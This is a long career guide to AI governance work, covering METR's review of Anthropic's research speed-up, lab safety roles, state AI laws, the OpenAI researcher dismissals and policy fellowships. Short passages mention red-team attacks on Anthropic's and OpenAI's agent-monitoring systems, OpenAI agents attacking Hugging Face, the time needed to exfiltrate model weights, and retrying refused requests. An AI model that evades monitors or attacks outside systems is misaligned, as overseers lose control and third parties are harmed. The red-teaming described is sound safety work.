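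METR found it harder to explain the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI. METR calls the attribution to AI very uncertain, and much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

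METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that might speed them up. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The private data let METR correct the impression Anthropic had given the public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated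 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been blunter about an earlier Anthropic report, concluding in May that it did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's access grew in the months after this criticism, so at least in this case Anthropic did not respond by restricting it.

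### Funding, pay and hiring at METR

Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months before August 2026. That is almost five times CAISI's funding for 2026, although METR may receive the money over several years. METR names more than a dozen sources of donations, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, so it may depend less on a single funder than GovAI or Epoch AI does. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also earns a little from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

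METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. In March 2026 it advertised a research post in Berkeley at $250,000 to $450,000 (METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*). The bottom of that range is about a third more than AISI's highest advertised salary, and the top is more than twice what most US federal employees can earn.

Candidates usually go through some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays for the tests and the trial where visa rules allow. It relies mainly on the work tests, which helps people who can do the job but lack an impressive CV.

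New staff have to get used to secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers also target METR. In 2026 somebody stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and attackers later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

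### Governance jobs inside the companies

A frontier AI company's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do when a model has them. METR helped propose such frameworks, and most large developers now have one. The staff who write them have to choose measurable thresholds. For example, a company that wants an early warning when AI doubles the speed of its research has to decide what counts as research progress, which earlier period to compare it with, and how to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring more people. The dispute over Anthropic's survey shows how easily such measurements can go wrong, even when a company has all the data.

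Other engineers test models before release. They do much the same work as AISI's testers, but they can start while a model is still training and can use versions without its usual refusals. They also work to the company's release schedule. If a result is ambiguous, someone has to decide whether to delay the model or release it with extra safeguards.

Security engineers protect the model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up two terabytes. If the servers that hold it can send out only 10 megabits a second, a thief needs about 18 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. The same servers may have to handle customer requests, so engineers cannot disconnect them. Security engineers also have to monitor the company's own AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring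 its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

Engineers at AI companies also help answer regulators' questions. When the European AI Office asks how a company monitors the use of its models, a lawyer may draft the reply, but an engineer has to find the logs and explain what they would miss. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* warns that governance jobs can be less technical than they sound. Answering regulators probably involves more writing than building.

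Pay varies widely with seniority. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who runs its safety framework, at $555,000 a year plus shares, but few applicants could hope for such a post. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of leading AI companies, so its salary range may be a better guide to what a company pays a researcher before shares. 80,000 Hours points out that the pay gap between companies and policy organisations widens with seniority.

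### State laws that create safety work

For years, companies could choose whether to write a safety framework and whether to follow it. Starting in January 2026, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main companies affected | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies |
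| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under SB 53, a developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally. Evaluation staff produce most of the material for both documents.

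New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents will change the work more than its fines will. A company with 15 days can investigate what an agent did before deciding whether to report it. With 72 hours, it needs engineers on call who can reconstruct an incident over a weekend, and a definition of "serious" that they can apply quickly. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, so a company that takes these duties seriously is probably more worried about publicity, lawsuits or the much larger European fines.

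Engineers cannot tell from either law how many jobs to expect. A company can assign the new duties to existing staff, and some companies had published frameworks long before California required them.

### Licensed auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would have required frontier companies to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. CAISI would also have supervised the auditors, according to Transformer, and could presumably have refused to license any without enough expertise or independence. The draft stalled, but the idea could return in another bill.

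A licence alone would not make an auditor independent. If companies chose and paid their auditors, as they do for financial audits, a strict firm might lose customers to a lenient one. METR avoids this by refusing the companies' money, but few commercial firms could do the same. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. If audits became compulsory, consultancies like Accenture might well supply many of the jobs.

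Auditors also need a standard to check against. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, doubts that one exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and good results on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to publish their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The redactions in METR's Anthropic assessment seriously hinder this.

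METR has been wary of the word "auditor". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. One worry was that people would assume METR was monitoring every company and would warn of any danger. METR now has much deeper access to at least one company, but that access still depends on the company's consent.

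80,000 Hours expects auditing to grow as more AI rules take effect. The states do not require audits, but companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Those pledges should create some demand before Congress acts.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

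OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say which information they had shared or which policies they had broken, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

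Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The Associated Press gives no separate explanation for Wang's dismissal.

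The three also said in the letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something that company policy forbids sharing. A company can also enforce a vague policy more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the policy and the messages. The dismissals did not publicly end METR's relationship with OpenAI, since METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October.

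SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger, but only if they report it to certain parties, including the state attorney general, a federal authority, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so a researcher working with outside evaluators would be wise to get written permission for what they may share.

### Working inside or outside a company

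People who favour working inside AI companies argue that the important decisions happen there. Someone on a governance team can see a model before anybody outside and argue for delaying it, while an outside evaluator may get a few weeks and incomplete data. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that internal choices affect which models a company releases and what it tells regulators. Companies also pay well, although METR has shown that a well-funded non-profit can too.

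People who prefer to work outside AI companies answer that a company can overrule or dismiss its own safety staff, and that employees with valuable shares have a reason to want the next release to succeed. They also argue that skilled people help a company compete even when they work on safety, because safer models are easier to sell. 80,000 Hours recommends reading its separate advice on these concerns before applying to a frontier company. An outsider can publish an unwelcome conclusion, as METR did in May, and is less open to the charge of helping a company compete, though a developer can still use a good outside test to improve its models.

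Embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test, but its staff used Anthropic's equipment, offices and free tokens, and could not have made their assessment without them. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

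A team's authority matters a lot for an engineer choosing where to work. An applicant to a company can ask whether its safety staff have ever delayed a release and who can overrule them. Someone considering an outside evaluator can ask what it may publish if the company objects. People also move from outside evaluators to AI companies and back. Korbak and Balesni both joined OpenAI after leading a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. When they led the paper, Korbak was at AISI and Balesni was at Apollo.

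## Advising Congress and federal agencies through placement programmes

Congress can make a voluntary AI test legally mandatory, but few members or their staff have trained as engineers. Placement fellowships pay a specialist to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, usually for about a year. The specialist takes instructions from the host office, as its permanent staff do.

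### A technical adviser's week

A member's personal staff cover everything the office deals with, so an adviser there may work on broadband as well as AI. Committee staff specialise in the subjects their committee oversees and do more of the drafting, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. The committees it recommends include the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST.

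Suppose a senator will question an AI company's executive on Thursday. The company says its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. On Monday, the senator's adviser reads the company's test report and points out that an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, and only the company has the data. The adviser therefore drafts a question about how often the model complies when someone keeps trying, and a follow-up in case the executive doesn't know. The briefing has to fit on about a page, because the senator may have only a few minutes to read it.

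An adviser might work on the definitions in a draft bill. If the bill covers anyone whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the drafters have to decide whose training counts. A start-up that adapts Llama 3.1 405B with another 10^22 FLOP adds less than 0.03% to the original total. If the bill counts all the training, the start-up has the same duties as Meta. If it counts only the start-up's own share, a large company could avoid the duties by having a subsidiary do the first part of the training. The adviser can't settle which mistake is worse, but can make sure the drafters know they are choosing between the two.

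Advisers in agencies do similar work on regulations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, arranged a fellowship at BIS for one data scientist. The fellow studied whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

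### A fellow in the office behind the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, hosted a Horizon fellow in 2025. During that time, his office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia campaigned successfully to have it taken out.

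The bill shows what a technical adviser could contribute. It was based on the assumption that American buyers were short of chips, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that access to chips was not holding American companies back. To check, an adviser could ask cloud providers how long they wait for deliveries and compare the answers with the volume of exports. Someone also had to define which chips the bill covered and when an order counted as delayed.

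It is not known whether the fellow did any of this, and Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked. The idea outlasted the bill, since the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule bars exports to China from delaying any American order. But the department could easily have thought of this requirement without Banks or the fellow.

### Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists and engineers in Congress since 1973. TechCongress, which began in 2016, places technologists there. Horizon, the newest of the three, concentrates on emerging technology, so an engineer who wants to work on AI is more likely to do so through Horizon than through AAAS, whose fellows work on subjects ranging from fisheries to space.

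| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual applicant | Specialist in an emerging technology, with no fixed degree requirement | Technologist, with no advanced degree required | Scientist with a doctorate, or engineer with a master's and three years' experience |
| Host | Congress, agencies or think tanks | Congress | Mainly Congress and agencies |
| Length | 6 or 12 months, with renewal possible after 12 | About a year | One year, which agencies may renew |
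| Who pays | Horizon, from donations | TechCongress, from donations | Scientific societies, AAAS or the host agency |

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's terms for 2027. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, receive a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Mid-level fellows, who have more experience or a PhD, receive $130,000. Horizon has added a senior level for people with about 12 years' experience, at $190,000 or more. All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development, which brings a mid-level fellow's total to $150,000, close to the middle of GovAI's range for a Research Fellow in Washington.

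Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and most fellows will start work in the summer of 2027. They first take an online course in how the government works and how to write policy memos. The course is part-time, so they can fit it around a job. They then spend April and May finding a host, with Horizon's help. Horizon also has a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people with relevant experience who can start at once in an executive branch office. According to its advertisement, as reposted by Opportunity Desk, a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity is slowing the federal response.

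The Horizon Institute for Public Service wrote in an early 2026 job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35. It reports that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. This figure would be more informative if it separated government jobs from think tank jobs. People who apply for the fellowship already want to work in policy, so some of them would have found policy jobs without it.

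The Federation of American Scientists runs a different kind of programme, in which fellows develop policy proposals. According to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), 3,700 people applied for the latest AI safety fellowship. The fellows' subjects include how the government evaluates frontier models before using them, protection against biological threats, and the workforce needed to keep AI systems safe. The programme may suit an engineer who already has a policy idea better than a year advising a senator would.

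### Tech Force and earlier recruitment schemes

The government also recruits technologists directly. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced Tech Force, a programme to bring in engineers and modernise federal technology, with a planned first cohort of 1,000. By comparison, President Biden's AI Talent Surge had hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, an existing early-career scheme, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

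Tech Force started slowly. By May 2026 it had made up to 200 hires, but only 10 had begun work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. If Tech Force keeps adding roughly 90 people a month, as it did between June and November, it will reach 1,000 around May 2027. Even then it would replace only about a twentieth of the almost 20,000 technology workers the Trump administration pushed out in 2025.

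Agencies' hiring procedures caused much of the delay. Personnel offices weren't used to choosing from a central list of candidates, and they were unsure which of the usual rules applied. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post, which may discourage other officials from criticising a hiring scheme in public.

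Tech Force recruits serve two-year terms on salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, about twice what a Horizon junior fellow earns. They enter at grade 14, one of the highest on the General Schedule, although some have only just left university. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience typical of that grade, and wondered how their colleagues would react. The Digital Corps starts people at grade 9, which pays $86,000 in Washington, and tries to move them into permanent posts. As of May, it had not taken on a new class in Trump's second term.

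About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, help train the recruits and can lend managers to the government. The Justice Department has said these managers may keep deferred pay from their companies, which worries ethics experts. For example, an Nvidia manager who was still due company shares would have a conflict of interest in any work on chip exports.

Few of the jobs in these placement programmes are in AI governance. Two fellows in the U.S. Digital Corps built a public dashboard for the organ transplant system, and fewer organs then went to patients out of turn. Presidential Innovation Fellows, who are more experienced, have worked on a law that requires companies to report cyber incidents and on preparing Veterans Affairs staff to use AI, according to the General Services Administration. In June the Pentagon started War Force, its own track within Tech Force (Graham,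 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). An engineer who wants to work on AI policy should find out which agency and team they would join before accepting a place.

There is no sign of a shortage of applicants. NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, received 250 applications for 20 places in its first cohort and 3,000 applications two cohorts later. Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project said about 11,000 technologists had told her organisation they were interested in government work. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, she suggested that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Many of these applicants may know little about AI, but at their current hiring speed, agencies would struggle to recruit those who know it well.

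### Do Horizon's fellows extend a funder's influence?

Open Philanthropy, which has also supported several AI policy think tanks, gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks, some of whom were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Bordelon described the fellows as closely tied to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks, which critics feared would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) went further and called the influence covert.

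Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, that it doesn't select fellows for their views, and that the host office directs their work. Some evidence supports this. When the Washington Examiner article appeared, nine fellows had worked for Republican offices in Congress and six for Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays opposing heavy AI regulation or disputing that AI threatens human survival.

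Other evidence supports the critics. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon mentions work "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. But Republicans who worry about China's military want the same controls, and Banks needed little encouragement from a foundation to take an interest in them.

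Horizon also says its donors span the ideological spectrum, which is difficult to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave 39% of that total under its own name. Another 58% came through three large organisations that pass on other people's donations, so the public can't see whose money it was.

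Open Philanthropy's money plausibly changed which experts were available to Congress, though nobody has published evidence that it told a fellow what to recommend. An overworked congressional office will probably accept a free adviser on AI risk even if it would never have paid for one, and the adviser then helps decide what the member hears about. Industry money raises the same problem. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate. Congress could rely less on donors if it paid for more technical advice itself, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment until 1995.

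### After a federal AI post

Fellows often use a placement to change careers, but for senior officials, a federal post mostly reinforced the careers they already had, according to Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study of 27 former chief AI officers at federal agencies.

This isn't surprising, because many chief AI officers also hold another senior technology post. FedScoop lists the Commerce Department's chief information officer and Veterans Affairs' chief technology officer among them. Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been a data science lead there. He is now chief AI officer at GroundVue, a company that helps local officials analyse public meetings, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. The study is small, and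 its subjects were already well established when they took the post, so it is weak evidence of what a 28-year-old engineer would do after a year in the Senate.

### Committee jobs after January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In the House, the majority party customarily gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget, so on a committee with 60 staff, about 20 posts would move from Republicans to Democrats. The split in the Senate depends more on negotiation and the size of the majority. Democratic chairs will also decide which hearings to hold and which bills to take up, including any new attempt to create an AI regulator.

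Engineers willing to work for Democrats should find more committee openings than at any time in the past two years. Republican offices will have less money for specialists, which may make fellows with outside funding more attractive to them. Horizon's next fellows won't look for hosts until April, and by then the new chairs will probably have filled many of their permanent posts. 80,000 Hours considers work for the majority more influential but thinks a minority job is still good preparation for the next change of control.

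Almost all of these jobs are partisan. A past donation to one party can rule someone out of many jobs with the other, and political posts in agencies will keep going to Republicans while Trump is president. Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire green card holders, but few do, and noncitizens have a better chance at think tanks. A security clearance can take many months, and current marijuana use generally disqualifies an applicant, even where state law allows it.

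The hours are long and turnover is high. Congressional staff can lose their jobs when their member loses an election, and a career post in an agency is less safe than it used to be. About a quarter of the federal AI job listings that Brookings examined dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation, and much easier to fire, when mass dismissals began in February 2025. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that had built digital services for other agencies for years, so experience offered little protection either.

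## Fellowships, courses and other ways in

Horizon fellows take instructions from their host office. A research fellowship gives a newcomer more freedom but less time, usually about three months to produce a paper or policy brief under supervision. Most programmes reject at least nine in ten applicants, so an engineer who wants to change fields needs to know how they select people and how to enter the field without a programme.

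### Courses to take first

BlueDot Impact's free online course takes about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour small-group discussion. Applicants need no technical background, and the course includes no research placement, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

BlueDot Impact has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, so taking one of its courses won't make an applicant stand out. The courses are more useful as an easy way for engineers to find out whether they enjoy policy questions. GovAI also runs a part-time course on US AI policy, which takes about five hours a week from September to December.

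### The main fellowships compared

GovAI pays the same in early 2027 as it did in summer 2026, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a large AI safety fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, has raised its pay from $15,000 to $19,200, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The basic stipend in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* is $18,000, up from $15,000 the previous summer.

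The terms below are for early 2027, except those for Pivotal (summer 2026) and Talos (spring 2026). The latest published figure for Talos's placement pay is from 2024, when the programme was called the EU Tech Policy Fellowship (*Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*).

| Programme | Length | Pay | Location | Work permission | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | In person | Fellows must already have the right to work in the US | Research of the fellow's choice on US policy |
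| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 | In person | Sponsors three-month visas | Research of the fellow's choice |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | J-1 visas for the US, no visa support for London | Research on a mentor's agenda |
| ERA | 10 weeks | £10,000 | Cambridge, UK | Visa support | Research on AI safety, governance or technical governance |
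| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | London | Help may be available | Research with an outside mentor |
| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Washington, London or remote | No US or UK work visas | Policy research or practical policy work |
| Talos | 8 weeks online and a week in Brussels, then 4–6 months' placement for some | €2,000 a month during the placement (2024) | Mostly Brussels | Strong preference for EU citizens | A policy brief, then work for the host |

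MATS is worth the most to many applicants because it also pays for housing, weekday meals and travel. It provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. GovAI pays slightly more per week in Washington, but fellows have to find and pay for their own housing.

An engineer who needs a visa can apply to MATS, ERA or GovAI's London programme. IAPS accepts remote fellows from many countries, but they must attend the first two weeks in Washington and arrange their own visas for the visit.

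ERA appears to suit hardware engineers best because it has a separate stream for technical AI governance that covers compute thresholds and hardware-enabled verification. IAPS's 2026 mentors included Onni Aarne, who works on compute policy, and Mauricio Baker, who studies how to verify international agreements on AI. MATS had tracks for technical governance and compute infrastructure in summer 2026 but has neither in winter 2027. Applicants with those interests now have to look for suitable mentors in tracks such as policy and governance or systems security.

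Fellows on the Talos placement track face an extra risk, because Talos Network moves anyone who can't find a host to the training track, which has no paid placement. Most of Talos Network's money has historically come from Coefficient Giving, and it has found that some European government bodies are reluctant to take fellows paid by a single American donor. It has been trying to raise €200,000 elsewhere for such placements.

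Smaller programmes can suit compute specialists. MIRI's *Announcing* describes a mostly remote, eight-week technical governance fellowship in early 2026 for 5 to 20 people, paying $1,200 a week.

Many fellows stay longer than the advertised term. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month and accepts over 80% of the fellows who apply for one. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks. Anyone taking leave from a job may want to ask their employer early whether a three-month leave could be extended to nine months.

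### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

For summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers from a pool of 2,203 applicants (5.7%), according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, its unusually detailed account of its selection process.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
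| Received an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants described their experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model scored the rest, and about 60% were eliminated. Those still in the running applied to individual mentors, whose teams set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted.

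For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, research skills counted for half of the second-stage score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

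Suppose a chip designer scores 8 out of 10 for research, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 7 for software engineering, 8 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The technical score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.7. If MATS classes chip design as distant, the total is:

0.50 × (8 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 5.7 + 0.15 × 7 ≈ 5.4

The same person would score 7.0 with directly relevant research and 6.4 with adjacent research. The formula does not score hardware knowledge separately, so a chip designer applying to this track would gain a lot from one project that is clearly about AI.

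The results differed considerably by track.

| Track chosen | Applied | Could apply to mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

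Applicants could choose several tracks, so the offers in the table add up to more than 126. Some of the 20 people who chose technical governance and got an offer may have got it for a project in another track.

Only six of the 277 people who chose the compute infrastructure track got offers. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 4.6%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why it is lower than the overall rate of 5.7%. In MATS's figures, these applicants did worse than the empirical track at most stages, although MATS comments that they did better. They had the lowest pass rates of any track in each of the first two stages, and 23% of them failed the initial screen, compared with 10% of all applicants. The track may have attracted engineers with little research experience, or it may have had few mentors. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

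### What predicted an offer, and what predicted good work

The second-stage score predicted fairly well whom the mentors would rank. MATS (2026) found that a random ranked applicant had a higher score than a random unranked one 82% of the time. That figure overstates how well the score predicted rankings, because the score also affected who could apply to mentors. Among applicants who got that far, the figure was 68%. Mentors almost never ranked anyone whose score was near the bottom of this group.

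The most useful references came from people at AI safety organisations. Repeat applicants also did better, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. Applications with signs of AI-written text did worse, and MATS now bans applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows it.

MATS may not be able to tell from applications who will do good research. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings mentors later gave. All the application information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Each figure comes from only 55 to 67 fellows, and samples that small tend to make predictions look more accurate than they are.

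Mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in, so the coding result can't show how a weak programmer would have done. The data do suggest that an applicant with a decent score would gain more from spending the next weekend on a research project than on more coding practice. A rejection is also weak evidence about someone's ability, since applications poorly predict performance even among those who get in.

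### What fellows do afterwards

The broadest look at fellowship alumni covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programmes, including all six compared above. Of these people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% afterwards, with some in both groups.

About 20% of ERA's fellows did another fellowship afterwards, but only 7% of MATS's did. There were 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, in either direction, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Severin Field, for example, was an engineer at Intel and did the MATS fellowship before joining IAPS as a fellow.

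The person who collected the profiles thought it was inefficient for so many people to do repeat fellowships. A second fellowship may be reasonable for someone changing subject, since it can provide a mentor in the new one. But some fellows may have done another because they couldn't find a permanent job. The data don't include their reasons.

About 80% of the alumni appeared to be still working in AI safety, but this is not strong evidence that fellowships lead to careers. The profiles cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of the alumni and only 40% of the others had stayed, the figure for all alumni would be 60%. The coding was also quick, with AI tools extracting the data and a person judging what counted as AI safety.

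There is also no comparison group. Fellowships choose people who already want to work in the field and have some of the skills, and many would have entered it anyway. MATS could investigate this by tracking the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list alongside the fellows who only just got in. The sample would be small, but the two groups should be much more alike than fellows and the general public.

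The programmes' own figures have the same weakness. Talos Network counts 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, in jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. The figure doesn't show whether those alumni achieve more than the people their employers would otherwise have hired, a question one reader raised.

In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 cited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, so satisfied alumni were probably more likely to answer.

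### The odds of getting a place

Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, put acceptance rates for programmes like theirs at 1% to 5%, and Pivotal's own at around 3%. If someone applies to six fellowships and has an independent 4% chance at each, the probability of at least one offer is:

1 − 0.96^6 ≈ 22%

But the outcomes aren't independent. Programmes look for similar people, and some share information or staff. Astra, another fellowship in Berkeley, reuses applicants' references and coding scores from MATS. A former IAPS fellow who now works at IAPS has interviewed candidates for ERA.

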